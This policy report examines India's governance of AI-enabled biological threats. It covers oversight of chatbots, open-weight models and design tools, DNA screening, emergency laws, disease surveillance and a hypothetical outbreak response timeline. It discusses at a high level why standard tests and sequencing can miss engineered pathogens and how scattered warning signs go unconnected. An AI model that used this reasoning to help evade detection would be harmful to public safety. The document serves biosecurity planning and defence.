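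These figures don't measure how much risky biology India does. Most of the money comes from ordinary products, and one small virology laboratory could matter more to biosecurity than a factory that sells a billion dollars' worth of enzymes. The figures are still politically important because they show ministers what they might lose if safety rules drove companies away.

### AI and biology at the New Delhi summit

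In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. Shortly before it, Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative complained that the combination of AI and biology wasn't getting the attention it needed. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the summit's seven themes, but the event focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI.

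At least one session dealt with biosecurity directly. According to Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), a biosecurity specialist on the panel cited an estimate that more than 1,500 biological design tools exist. He argued that the risk was moving from the laboratory to the design stage, while oversight still depended heavily on inspecting buildings and tracking materials. He didn't think a single authority in Delhi could manage this. He wanted to train the biosafety and information-security officers who already work at each institution, and to add questions about AI to grant reviews.

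Another panellist favoured assessing design tools before release, but warned against treating open-source software as dangerous in itself, because scientists in poorer countries depend on it. Under a proposed system of tiered access, most tools would stay open and only researchers with verified credentials could use the riskiest functions. The panel also discussed having an independent institute review the risks every six months.

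These were good ideas from people who know the subject, but a panel can't commit the government to anything. The head of DBT spoke at the biomanufacturing session, and Voice&Data's account of it contains nothing about deliberate misuse. If DBT wants biosecurity to be part of BioAI, it will have to discuss biomanufacturing and misuse together.

### Who could act on a foreign model?

If a student in Jaipur asks an American chatbot for help with something dangerous, the company that runs the chatbot can refuse, close the account or report the student to the police. No other organisation can see the conversation as it happens.

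The Indian government can block online services under Section 69A of the IT Act to protect national security or public order, as it did with TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. Blocking a major chatbot would cut off millions of honest users, and a determined attacker could probably get around it, so blocking is more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a safety measure. Government departments could also refuse to buy models whose developers won't share their biological test results. A new law could go further and require tests before a company offers a powerful model in India.

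Universities and companies can decide which models their staff use for work. They can't do much about a personal account on somebody's phone.

Officials also worry that Indian data leaves the country through foreign models. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, warned in October that private foreign models might learn from what Indians type into them, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. India is therefore turning to open-weight models, which organisations can run on their own computers.

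If a virology institute moves from a foreign chatbot to an open model on its own server, its unpublished results stay in India, which is good for security. But the institute also loses the protection of the foreign company's filters and misuse investigators. It would have to log requests and look for suspicious ones itself, and no current rule clearly requires this.

### Who could act on an Indian model?

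The government has much more influence over models it helps pay for. In November 2026 MeitY unveiled three new models from Indian companies. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and is meant for mathematics, coding and reasoning, according to the Financial Express article *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Nothing suggests any of the three poses a biological risk. But the next generation will be more capable, and some will probably be built for scientists.

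The IndiaAI Mission gives developers computing time and funding, partly in return for equity in their companies. It could make biological safety tests a condition of that support without any new law. It also makes their models available through AIKosh, a government-run repository, so it can check them just before release.

The November models can run on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. That suits a defence laboratory or a hospital with sensitive records. It also means the developer can't see how people use the models, so any testing has to happen beforehand.

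A company that trains a model with private money doesn't have to accept any of these conditions. For now, the government can only ask it to follow the guidelines.

### Who could act on a design tool that anyone can download?

Design tools that anyone can download are the hardest to control. Suppose a university group in Europe publishes the weights of a tool that redesigns viral proteins, and a researcher in Chennai downloads it. The European group could have left hazardous data out of the training set or kept the weights private. Its funder could have required a risk assessment, and the website that hosts the files could still remove them. None of them answers to the Indian government, and removing the files wouldn't affect the copy in Chennai.

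A researcher's employer could require her to declare that she uses an AI tool, and her biosafety committee could ask about it when she applies to build something. If she orders DNA, the supplier may check the sequence. It is too late to control the tool itself, so these controls all apply to what she does with it.

India has better options when its own scientists develop the tool. DBT could require the people it funds to assess a tool's risks before they publish its weights. Butchello recommends that funders do this and pay for the safeguards, since a small laboratory may not have anyone who knows how to test for misuse. The assessment could be a short form for most tools, such as one that predicts which enzymes survive in hot water. A tool trained to predict how viruses escape immunity would need a review by outside experts.

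### Voluntary guidance or legal duties?

The government originally argued that guidance should be voluntary because India has a great deal to gain from AI and heavy rules could stop small companies from getting started. Officials also think that most of India's work is on applications rather than the most advanced models, so they see no reason to slow down. They worry that a rule strict enough for a bank or a power station would burden everyone else. As one MeitY official told Hindustan Times, "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

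Another argument for voluntary guidance is that AI changes so quickly that a detailed law could be out of date before Parliament passed it. Sachdeva thinks guidance may be more realistic than a large statute that takes three years to draft. But he adds that nobody knows whether the approach works, because no serious harm has tested it yet.

Critics say the voluntary approach leaves gaps, especially on autonomous AI agents and on who is accountable when something goes wrong. According to the Hindustan Times opinion article, foreign governments and companies are writing the standards now, and India will have to accept them if it can't test models itself. Butchello argues that India can still build safeguards in from the start, which is easier than adding them later. He wants strict oversight for high-risk uses such as pathogen research and light rules for uses such as farm biotechnology.

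The government's arguments are convincing for most AI but weak for the small part that could contribute to an outbreak. A start-up that makes a bad shopping app loses customers, so it has reason to be careful even without a law. But a developer who releases a dangerous design tool would suffer almost none of the harm from an epidemic. Voluntary measures also favour the least careful developer, just as they favour DNA suppliers that skip screening.

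Legal duties for this small group needn't affect the rest of the industry. The official's point about different sectors supports such duties, since biology could have strict rules while shopping apps have hardly any. Deciding which tools belong in the group is difficult, and India doesn't yet have an institution with the expertise to do it. If a law required biological tests before the Safety Institute could run or check them, developers would be left to assess their own tools.

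## Could India detect and handle a deliberate outbreak?

If somebody gets past the checks on laboratories, DNA orders and AI tools, India depends on its doctors and health officers to notice the outbreak. They would probably spot a disease that filled the hospitals of a big city. It could take them much longer to work out that the pathogen was new, and longer still to learn that somebody had released it on purpose. Governments would have plenty of legal power to act in the meantime. But India has no modern law for health emergencies, and its official plans don't settle who is in charge when an outbreak might also be a crime.

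### The Epidemic Diseases Act, 1897

The colonial government passed this Act to fight bubonic plague in Bombay. According to Srivastava in *Decoded*, it had only four sections over three pages. A state government can use it when a dangerous epidemic disease has broken out or threatens to, and ordinary laws aren't enough. The state can then issue whatever temporary rules it thinks necessary, such as rules for inspecting travellers or isolating people who may be infected.

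Because the Act does not list specific diseases, a state could use it against an engineered virus as easily as against plague. It might not cover a toxin such as ricin, because a mass poisoning may not count as an epidemic disease. The Act also has no provisions for disease surveillance, laboratory testing or vaccine distribution, and it sets no time limit on restrictions.

Until 2020 the central government could do little under the Act except inspect ships at ports and detain people travelling on them. In April 2020 it issued an ordinance, a temporary law it can make when Parliament isn't sitting. PRS Legislative Research, which explains Indian bills and laws, reports that the ordinance came amid news of violence against health workers. Anyone who attacks a health worker during an epidemic now faces three months to five years in prison, or up to seven years if the injuries are serious. The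 ordinance also let central officials inspect trains, buses and aircraft. Parliament made these changes permanent in September 2020.

### The Disaster Management Act, 2005

Parliament passed the Disaster Management Act a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami. The Act set up disaster authorities at the national, state and district levels (Rout, 2024, *The Disaster Management (Amendment) Bill, 2024*). The Prime Minister chairs the National Disaster Management Authority (NDMA). The Act covers natural and man-made disasters, so a deliberate outbreak or a mass poisoning would qualify if it was too big for the local community to cope with.

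The district authorities have the most practical powers. They can restrict traffic, control who enters or leaves an area, take over private facilities, and order any local department to help. The National Disaster Management Authority's *National Disaster Management Guidelines—Management of Biological Disasters* (2008) interpret these powers as a legal basis for quarantine and for using private hospitals.

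An amendment to the Act took effect on 9 April 2025, according to a notification from the Ministry of Home Affairs (2025). It lets states create separate disaster authorities for large cities and gives legal status to the National Crisis Management Committee, a group of senior officials led by the Cabinet Secretary, India's top civil servant.

The amended Act excludes law-and-order situations from "man-made causes", which could cause trouble in a biological attack. India Environment Portal's *The Disaster Management (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) says the exclusion is meant to stop officials from using disaster powers for routine policing. But a biological attack is a crime as well as a health emergency, so someone objecting to a quarantine order could argue that the Act did not apply. This argument would probably fail, because the disaster is the illness and death, whatever caused them, and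 only the hunt for the attacker is a matter of law and order. Still, Parliament could have prevented the argument by mentioning epidemics and bioterrorism in the definition.

### What COVID-19 showed about these laws

In March 2020, states used the 1897 Act to issue their own COVID-19 regulations. ILMS Academy, a legal education website, lists examples from Telangana, Kerala, Delhi, Maharashtra and Karnataka. Odisha's government evidently found the Act too weak. On 7 April, its governor issued an ordinance that widened the state's powers and raised the penalties for breaking the rules, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Epidemic Diseases (Amendment) Ordinance, 2020*.

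The 1897 Act didn't allow the central government to close shops and offices across the country, so it used the Disaster Management Act for the national lockdown. The government gave about four hours' notice and kept issuing COVID-19 orders under that Act for two years.

India can restrict movement nationwide almost overnight, but doing it well is much harder. When it did so in 2020, many migrant workers lost their wages and had no transport home, so they set off on foot. This risked spreading the disease, since people who leave a city can carry an infection with them. Many residents also fled Surat in 1994 during an outbreak of plague with more than 1,000 suspected cases and 52 deaths. An attacker might cause similar flight with a fairly small outbreak, particularly if people knew it was deliberate.

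Sharma found that India had not used the time between outbreaks to write national guidelines for infectious diseases, and relied mostly on ad hoc notices and WHO's advice. That would be a serious weakness in an attack, because the health ministry would not have weeks of warning from outbreaks in other countries.

### Proposals for a new emergency law

In September 2024 an expert group appointed by NITI Aayog recommended a Public Health Emergency Management Act. The group thought the 1897 Act was too vague and the Disaster Management Act wasn't designed for health emergencies. Its proposed law would cover bioterrorism as well as epidemics, define the powers of central and state bodies, and set up permanent teams of public health specialists. The group also proposed a dedicated fund and a committee of senior officials, led by the Cabinet Secretary, to prepare for outbreaks and manage the response.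 It wanted India to be able to respond effectively within 100 days of an outbreak. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had already called for the 1897 Act to be overhauled or replaced.

The proposal is still a recommendation, and the government doesn't seem to have introduced a bill based on it. Past attempts give reason to doubt that it will do so quickly. The National Disaster Management Authority wrote in 2008 that the health ministry was revising a draft Public Health Emergencies Bill after hearing from the states. The bill was meant to replace the 1897 Act and to cover bioterrorism. The ministry published another draft in 2017. When COVID-19 arrived, the states still had only the 1897 Act and their own public health laws.

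Health is a state subject, so states may see a strong central law as a loss of power. Civil liberties are another concern, since a law that makes it easy to detain infected people can also make it easy to detain others. But India already has sweeping emergency powers with few limits. A good new law would mostly add rules that existing laws leave out, such as who has to report an unusual illness, who can share patients' samples, how long restrictions can last, and how people can appeal.

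### The 2008 guidelines

The government still relies on NDMA's old guidelines on biological disasters. When a member of Parliament asked about biological attacks in July 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biological Attacks in the Country* (2024) cited the guidelines. The ministry said it had no specific information about a threat and described the government as "fully prepared". It also mentioned a health ministry crisis plan, last updated in October 2023. The health ministry had sent every state a model plan to adapt.

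The guidelines list clues that can help doctors and health officers recognise an attack. Some are medical, such as a common disease that is much more severe than usual, or a microbe with unexpected resistance to drugs. Others concern the pattern of cases, such as several diseases breaking out together, or genetically identical microbes appearing in distant places. Clues from outside medicine include intelligence reports and a jump in pharmacy orders for antibiotics.

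These clues are reasons to investigate, but few of them are strong evidence that an outbreak was deliberate. One is an outbreak in people that follows a recognised outbreak in animals, which natural bird flu would also produce. Another is a single case of an uncommon disease, but a country of India's size will see many of those.

NDMA's guidelines also assume that attackers would choose from a narrow range of pathogens, while natural outbreaks could involve many more. That was reasonable in 2008, when an attacker's best option was usually an organism that earlier weapons programmes had studied, and it may still be right for most attackers. But AI tools for biological design could eventually widen the range for a skilled group, which would make a plan based on a short list of agents, with vaccines and tests for each, much less useful.

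It is hard to tell how much of the guidelines the states have carried out. NDMA set targets for the following eight years, including a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2019) told Parliament that it had written procedures for terrorist attacks with biological agents and sent them to the states, which were supposed to write their own. Neither the targets nor the ministry's statement shows whether staff at a particular hospital have read or practised the procedures.

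Indian officials have run at least one realistic test. In August 2024 they staged a mock outbreak in Ajmer, Rajasthan, to see how well medical, veterinary and wildlife teams could work together on a disease that had spread from animals. The exercise was good practice for much of what an attack would require, but it didn't test whether doctors and police could work together, which is probably the harder problem.

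### How would anyone notice?

India's main system for spotting outbreaks is the Integrated Disease Surveillance Programme, which began in 2004. Village health workers report symptoms, doctors report likely diagnoses and laboratories report confirmed ones. Each district has a surveillance unit that looks for unusual increases in cases and a rapid response team that can investigate them. Since 2021 staff have entered reports on an online platform, where officials can see them almost immediately. Reporting was mostly weekly before then.

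Ten pneumonia deaths in a week might be ordinary for a large city in winter but alarming for a small town. If hospitals report irregularly, officials can't know what number is normal for an area and may miss an unusual increase. The National Disaster Management Authority pointed out this problem when the programme was new, and Sharma still found disease reporting inefficient in most states in 2020.

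Private hospitals are a particular difficulty. According to the 2008 guidelines, private providers deliver about 70 per cent of health services, mostly in cities. Someone who falls seriously ill in Mumbai is therefore quite likely to see a doctor whom the government does not employ or closely supervise.

Surveillance draws on news coverage as well as formal reports. Since 2022 the National Centre for Disease Control (NCDC), which runs the programme, has used an AI system called Health Sentinel to search online news in several Indian languages for signs of disease. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had processed more than 300 million articles and found about 95,000 health events. Experts at NCDC judged about 3,500 of these to be possible outbreaks. The system greatly reduces the amount of news people have to read, but the experts still had to reject about 96 per cent of what it found.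 It also can't find an outbreak that no journalist has written about.

Wastewater testing can find an infection before anybody sees a doctor, because people shed many viruses and bacteria into the sewers. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) tests wastewater under the National One Health Mission, which links work on diseases of people, livestock and wildlife. ICMR's head, Rajiv Bahl, has written that the council tests for 13 priority pathogens in 47 cities and will expand to 75 cities in 2027, according to The Indian Express.

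Adding 28 cities will do little to reveal a new pathogen, because tests for 13 known pathogens will normally find only those 13. Sewage testing can't identify who is ill, and it gives no information about villages and neighbourhoods without sewers. It is best for tracking a disease that officials already know about.

In an attack, an alert doctor may be more useful than any of these systems. NDMA cites the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which infected 22 people and killed five. A Florida doctor, Larry Bush, quickly recognised the first case, although he had little reason to expect anthrax.

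### Livestock and crops

An attacker who wanted to cause economic damage might choose cattle, poultry or wheat, which fewer people monitor for disease. Under a 2009 law on animal diseases, owners must report signs of listed diseases to a village official, who can tell a vet. The animal husbandry department collects reports from the states, and its high-security laboratory in Bhopal can test for the most dangerous diseases. For crops, the agriculture ministry launched an app in 2024 that uses AI to identify pests from farmers' photographs.

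These systems need farmers to cooperate, but a farmer who reports sick chickens may lose the whole flock. During the January 2008 bird flu outbreak in West Bengal, people who depended on poultry for food and income were reluctant to help at first. Prompt, fair compensation would therefore improve detection, perhaps more than a better app would.

Crop diseases can take even longer to detect. Parthenium, an invasive weed, entered India with imported wheat in the 1950s and later damaged fodder crops and harmed people's health. Its introduction was accidental, but a deliberate release could look the same until it had spread too far to remove.

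### Why a normal test can miss an engineered pathogen

Most laboratory tests can detect only the pathogens they were designed to find. A PCR test, the kind widely used during COVID-19, detects a short piece of genetic material from a particular pathogen. If that piece is missing or different, the test can come back negative even though the patient is infected. Such changes occur naturally. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus had a mutation that made one part of a common PCR test fail, although the other parts still worked.

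A correct test result can also mislead. If somebody altered a flu virus so that existing vaccines didn't work against it, a flu test might still be positive, and the doctor would reasonably treat the patient for ordinary flu. The change would only become apparent when vaccinated people kept falling ill or a laboratory sequenced the virus.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases to see what is there, so nobody has to guess the pathogen first. Chinese scientists used it to identify the COVID-19 virus in patients whose other tests hadn't explained their pneumonia. According to The Indian Express, India has set up five genomic and metagenomic hubs to get better at finding new or unknown pathogens.

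The method can miss a virus because most of the genetic material in a patient's sample comes from the patient. If one fragment in 100,000 comes from a virus (a hypothetical figure), a laboratory that reads ten million fragments will find about 100 from the virus, but one that reads 500,000 will find about five and could easily dismiss them. Reading more fragments costs more. Software would probably still recognise an engineered pathogen by its similarity to natural relatives, but a mostly new genome would be harder to interpret. A purified toxin may contain no genetic material, so chemists would have to look for it in other ways.

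Five hubs can't sequence samples from every patient with a fever in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. They will help only if doctors can recognize unusual cases and get samples to a hub quickly.

### Example: an unexplained illness in Nagpur

Suppose nine adults who don't know each other develop severe pneumonia within two days in Nagpur, a large city in Maharashtra. This timeline is invented and fairly optimistic.

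| Day | What happens | Who acts | Does the next step have a clear owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two private hospitals admit the patients, and routine tests find nothing | The hospitals' doctors | **No.** Neither hospital can see the other's cases, and it is unclear who must report an illness without a name |
| 2 | A doctor calls the local health office, which finds all nine cases | The district surveillance unit and its rapid response team | Yes. The team investigates and collects samples |
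| 3 | A public laboratory tests for more known diseases and finds nothing | The state health department, with help from NCDC and ICMR | **No.** It is unclear who must order metagenomic sequencing, or how soon |
| 4 | Officials isolate patients and trace their contacts | The state under the 1897 Act, or the district authority under the 2005 Act | Yes, though the two sets of powers overlap |
| 5 | Sequencing finds a virus with genetic changes that nobody has seen before | Laboratory scientists and health officials | **No.** The published plans don't specify what evidence requires a call to the police |
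| 6 | The police open a case | The state police, then the National Investigation Agency if the central government assigns it the case | Yes, for the criminal investigation |
| 8 | Ministers want to know whether the release was deliberate | Health, police and intelligence officials | **No.** No single body has the job of deciding |
| 9 | Patients appear in Hyderabad, in another state | The central government, through the National Crisis Management Committee | **No.** Either the health ministry or the home ministry could claim the lead |

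The first gap is probably the most dangerous. If one hospital has five of the patients and another has four, staff at each may think they are just having a bad week. If nobody connects the cases, every later step starts late. A rule that hospitals must report any cluster of severe illness they can't explain, even without a diagnosis, would be cheap and would also catch natural outbreaks.

The gap on day 3 exists partly because laboratories compete for the same small samples. Doctors want to identify the disease quickly and may use up the sample doing so. If the case later goes to court, prosecutors will need some of the sample and a record of everyone who handled it. Hospital staff who think they are treating ordinary pneumonia have no reason to keep such a record.

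On day 5, health officials may hesitate to call the police, because doing so could start a panic over a natural mutation. The police can investigate a crime, but an odd genetic sequence isn't obviously evidence of one.

International reporting is clearer. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between WHO's members, require a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. In India, NCDC is responsible for this and would probably have to notify WHO by about day 5, well before anybody knew how the outbreak began.

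### Who would be in charge?

Official documents differ on which ministry leads the response to a deliberate outbreak. One chapter of the 2008 guidelines makes the home ministry responsible for bioterrorism, but their summary has the health ministry coordinate the response to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. In its 2024 answer about biological attacks, the Ministry of Home Affairs itself described the health ministry as the lead for biological disasters. It added that the states have the primary responsibility for detecting and responding to them.

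These statements are compatible if the health ministry looks after patients while the home ministry deals with the threat. This division is sensible because patients need the same treatment whoever infected them. But some decisions fall to both ministries. For example, the police might want to keep a railway station open to watch a suspect, while doctors want to close it to slow the disease. The National Crisis Management Committee could settle that dispute in a national emergency, but it is less clear who would settle it in Nagpur on day 6.

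Choosing the lead ministry by the cause of an outbreak is also a poor idea in practice, because nobody may know the cause for a long time. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and about 750 people fell ill. Health investigators at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of its members.

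### How could investigators tell?

Genetic evidence can help trace the source of an outbreak. If a microbe from patients closely matches a strain that only a few laboratories hold, investigators know where to start. Sequencing may also show changes that are unlikely to have happened naturally, but a pathogen taken from a sick animal and released would show no sign of engineering. AI could also make tracing harder, because an AI-generated sequence may not resemble any particular laboratory's published work.

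Investigators would therefore need to combine the genome with ordinary detective work, such as finding out where the victims had been, who had access to the pathogen, what a suspect bought and whether anybody had made threats. Sharma reports that India's security agencies often bring in scientists from other departments, including defence researchers, to help with biological threats. This can work well if the agencies know whom to call, but without a standing team they could lose the first few days, when patients' memories are fresh and samples are easiest to collect.

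Officials could start a military crisis by blaming a neighbouring country for a natural outbreak, and if they dismissed a real attack as natural, the attacker could strike again. They should therefore be willing to say "we don't know yet" for weeks, and to tell the public how confident they are when they reach a conclusion.

### AI and false information during an outbreak

If an outbreak takes weeks to explain, people will form their own explanations in the meantime. In 2020, after a religious gathering in Delhi became a source of COVID-19 cases, social media users falsely accused Muslims of spreading the virus on purpose, and some Muslims were attacked or refused service. Anybody can now make a convincing fake video in a few minutes, which could make such accusations more believable.

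Sarawagi and Namdeo warn that people could now use AI-generated text, images and videos to damage trust in health authorities, delay the response and cause panic. They point out that poor communication did as much damage as the pathogen in some past outbreaks. In the Nagpur example, a fake recording of the city's health officer admitting to a laboratory leak could send thousands of people to the railway station, and one telling them that the danger was over might be worse.

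In a 2025 article cited by Sarawagi and Namdeo, the American doctor Jay Varma warned that someone could use AI to fake a bioterrorist attack. Dozens of invented patients and a few realistic hospital videos could occupy doctors and police. They could also mislead software such as Health Sentinel, which looks for outbreaks in the news. Officials would need to check quickly with hospitals whether the patients existed.

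Sarawagi and Namdeo propose rapid response teams to deal with false claims about biological and similar threats, and they want officials to use AI to spot coordinated campaigns. This should help with obvious cases, such as 5,000 new accounts posting the same video. But no software can tell whether a rumour about a mysterious illness is true when doctors don't know either. The labels India now requires on AI-generated content won't help much, because people who want to deceive will leave them off.

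Under the Disaster Management Act, anyone who spreads a false alarm that leads to panic can go to prison for up to a year. That could deter hoaxers, but it could also discourage a doctor from warning colleagues about several unusual cases of pneumonia. Since India's best chance of early detection is a doctor who speaks up, officials would do better to exempt good-faith warnings.

### How does India rank?

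The best-known comparison of countries' preparedness is the Global Health Security Index, produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security with the research company Economist Impact. In the 2021 edition, India scored 42.8 out of 100, above the average of 38.9, and ranked 66th of 195 countries. It had scored 46.5 and ranked 57th in the first edition in 2019, but the method changed in between, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that India became less prepared.

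Critics of the index point out that it ranked the United States first in 2019, and the country then had one of the world's largest death tolls from COVID-19. Early comparisons found little connection between countries' scores and how well they controlled the disease. The index's defenders reply that many countries missed or hid deaths, which made them look more successful than they were. In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for under-reporting and for the ages of the population, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States was still an exception.

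The index's researchers rely on public documents, so a country gets credit for a published plan even if nobody has practised it. This is a particular weakness for India, which has many plans. The 2021 scores are also too old to reflect the country's current wastewater network and sequencing hubs. An unannounced exercise in a few cities, starting with confusing test results at a private hospital, would give the government a much better idea of how prepared it is.

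## What would a national approach need to cover?

A national approach to AI-enabled biological threats would need to cover AI models, research, DNA orders, data, exports, disease surveillance and emergency response. India could start on all of these with circulars, grant conditions and changes to existing lists. It would probably need an Act of Parliament to regulate privately funded biological design done on computers, because no existing law clearly covers it. The home ministry has reportedly drafted a National Biosecurity Policy, but the government doesn't seem to have published it. A dozen authorities will also have to work together, and a small office with real powers would probably coordinate them better than a single national regulator would.

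### The draft National Biosecurity Policy

In 2026 Ajeet Gopchade, a member of the upper house of Parliament, called for a national biosecurity and biodefence strategy with a deadline. He wanted it to cover bioterrorism, biological warfare, laboratory accidents and new infectious diseases. He also said the home ministry had worked extensively with stakeholders on a draft policy, according to The Indian Express. Most of what the public knows about the draft comes from him.

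Officials have talked about existing work instead. The head of the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) wrote to Gopchade about wastewater testing and sequencing. Asianet Newsable reported that in March 2026 a junior home minister, Nityanand Rai, pointed to the national surveillance programme, the disaster authority's guidelines and the trained rescue battalions. No official confirms the draft in either news report.

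A draft probably exists, since a member of Parliament has little reason to invent one. But nobody outside government seems to know what it contains, when it is due or whether ministers support it. It could stay a draft for a long time, as the Public Health Emergencies Bill has.

Even if adopted, the policy would bind nobody outside government, like the counter-terrorism policy PRAHAR. Its most useful content would be a list of tasks, each with a named ministry and a deadline, and a decision on which tasks need legislation. As the policy's author, the home ministry may think carefully about terrorist plots, since it runs counter-terrorism, but much less about design software or published research.

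### What Indian researchers propose

In *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, a paper for the New Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, Ramakrishnan (2024) says India should first find out how serious the threat is. She recommends regular red-teaming, in which experts pose as attackers to test how much AI tools would help them. The exercises would reflect Indian conditions and include other technologies that might help an attacker, such as drones and 3D printing. She also recommends checks on DNA buyers, limits on some training data, and an AI safety institute whose work includes biosecurity.

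Ramakrishnan doubted that the AI of 2024 would lead to biological weapons. She argued that India's most dangerous armed groups are separatists and ethnic nationalists, who want public support and would lose it by spreading disease. This is a good argument about those groups, but it doesn't apply to everyone. If the police are right about the Gujarat ricin case, the accused worked for handlers abroad and had no local supporters to lose. AI models have also improved a great deal since she wrote, so her doubts about what they can do are now less convincing than her case for testing them.

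Ramakrishnan's most unusual proposal is a "dissuasion policy", in which India would publicise how difficult biological weapons are to make. According to US intelligence, al-Qaeda tried to make one partly because Americans kept saying they were cheap and easy to produce. The policy would cost almost nothing, and the Boston trial suggests that its message is still mostly true for beginners. But the message works only while it remains true, and it conflicts with the warnings officials need to give when they ask for money or tell laboratories to improve security.

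Sarawagi and Namdeo sort the risks into four domains: biological design tools, language models in dual-use research, false information during outbreaks, and cyberattacks on laboratories and data. They want India to extend its existing rules to cover each one. They worry about accidents as well as attacks. An amateur who trusts a chatbot's confident but wrong instructions could infect himself or release a pathogen from his kitchen, which no biosafety committee oversees. They therefore want language models to disclose their sources and how uncertain their answers are. This would help a careless hobbyist but would not stop someone who intends harm.

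They also want companies that make custom proteins and small molecules to check their customers, as DNA suppliers should. This deserves more attention than it gets, because if only DNA sellers have to check, a buyer might be able to order the finished protein instead of its gene.

Another proposal is that design tools should keep traceable records. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) suggest that each tool add a digitally signed entry to a design's history, so that any later change to the entry would be detectable. A DNA supplier that received an odd sequence could then see which tools had produced it. They find that the technology is ready and that the harder problems are institutional: no organisation exists to run the shared system, the work would fall more heavily on some researchers than others, and few institutions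 could review the records. The lack of review capacity would be a serious problem in India, where many biosafety committees have to meet only twice a year.

The Hindustan Times article that proposed a shared screening service focuses more on incentives. It argues that regulators should make near misses easy to report and attach consequences to hiding them, because a laboratory with a clean record may be careful or may simply not be reporting its near misses. India's current rules require reports but give laboratories little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones. A rule that protected prompt, honest reports from penalties would help with stolen samples, leaked data and suspicious orders.

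Next IAS's *Upgrading India’s Biosecurity in the Age of Biotechnology*, a coaching company's summary of an article in *The Hindu*, also calls for a national framework with "clear leadership and coordination mechanisms". That could mean one powerful authority or an office that coordinates the existing ones, and choosing between them is probably the hardest decision policymakers would face.

These proposals differ mainly on what to do first. Ramakrishnan would measure the threat before deciding how far to go, while Sarawagi and Namdeo would start closing gaps now. India can treat the gaps differently. Checks on DNA buyers are worth having whatever a red team finds, but restrictions on models are harder to justify without tests because they could heavily burden honest users and might target the wrong tools.

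### RAND's nine layers

In August 2026, the American research organisation RAND published a strategy with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks (RAND, 2026). The strategy assumes that a determined attacker can get around any single measure.

| Aim | RAND's measures | Position in India |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Mostly up to foreign developers |
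| Restrict access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | No general duty to screen |
| Deter attackers | Three: early warning, tracing the attacker, and rapid response to outbreaks | Surveillance and emergency powers exist, but no standing team traces attackers |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs | No Indian body has the job of collecting warnings |

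Different measures work against different attackers. A person working alone may give up if they can't get materials or information. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA and train its own models, so restrictions won't stop it, but it may hold back if it expects others to trace the attack and contain the outbreak quickly. A country that relies only on chatbot filters and DNA screening therefore has little protection against its most capable enemies.

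Of the strategy's parts, India most clearly lacks a way to combine weak warnings. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the report, explains that someone may try several AI models, ask several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different sellers, each of whom sees something only slightly odd. Suppose an AI company closes an account in Nagpur, a distributor in Hyderabad refuses an order, and a college in Pune rejects a strange application to use its laboratory. The police would want to know if the same person was behind all three, but at present each organisation would probably file its own note and do nothing more.

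Collecting such warnings would also put innocent people at risk. Most people who trigger one will be students, novelists or scientists with unusual projects, and they could stay in a database of suspects for years. Any Indian system would need a high threshold for sharing names, a deadline for deleting them, and a way for people to challenge mistakes. Parliament should set these limits, because a ministry that set its own could easily loosen them.

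RAND designed its strategy for events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as lead author Steph Guerra discusses in the RAND podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). A ricin poisoning or an attack on Indian wheat would fall far below that level, so India's approach would also need to cover toxins, crops and livestock. The strategy is based on an analysis of attackers and the steps they must complete. Nobody has measured how much the nine measures together would reduce the risk.

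### Which changes need a new law?

The government can act in three main ways. A department can issue a circular or change its grant conditions, which takes weeks or months but affects only organisations it already funds or regulates. A ministry can write new rules under an existing Act, which bind everyone the Act covers but can't go beyond what Parliament authorised. Only a new Act can create duties or crimes that have no basis in existing law.

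The legal steps in this table are interpretations of existing powers, and a ministry or court might read some of them differently.

| Function | What is missing | Who could do it | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Tests of whether a chatbot or design tool gives dangerous help | IndiaAI Safety Institute, with biologists from ICMR and the Department of Biotechnology (DBT) | Grant conditions for models the government supports; an Act for other developers |
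| Research review | A check on whether somebody could misuse the results | Institutional Biosafety Committees, with a national panel for hard cases | A DBT circular for laboratory work; probably an Act for private work done only on computers |
| DNA orders | A duty to check both the sequence and the buyer | DBT to set the standard, and a separate body to assess suppliers | Grant conditions now; a trade notification for imports; an Act to cover every seller and settle liability |
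| Hazardous data | A test for which results are too dangerous to share openly | Indian Biological Data Centre | New DBT protocols for publicly funded data; an Act for private data |
| Export of design tools | A clear entry for private tools that can redesign listed pathogens | Directorate General of Foreign Trade | A change to the SCOMET export list |
| Surveillance | A duty to report severe illness that nobody can explain | National Centre for Disease Control and state health departments | Circulars for government hospitals; state orders or rules for private ones |
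| Response | One lead from the first suspicion, and a clear point at which to call the police | Cabinet Secretariat, with the health and home ministries | A government order on who leads; an Act for time limits and appeals |

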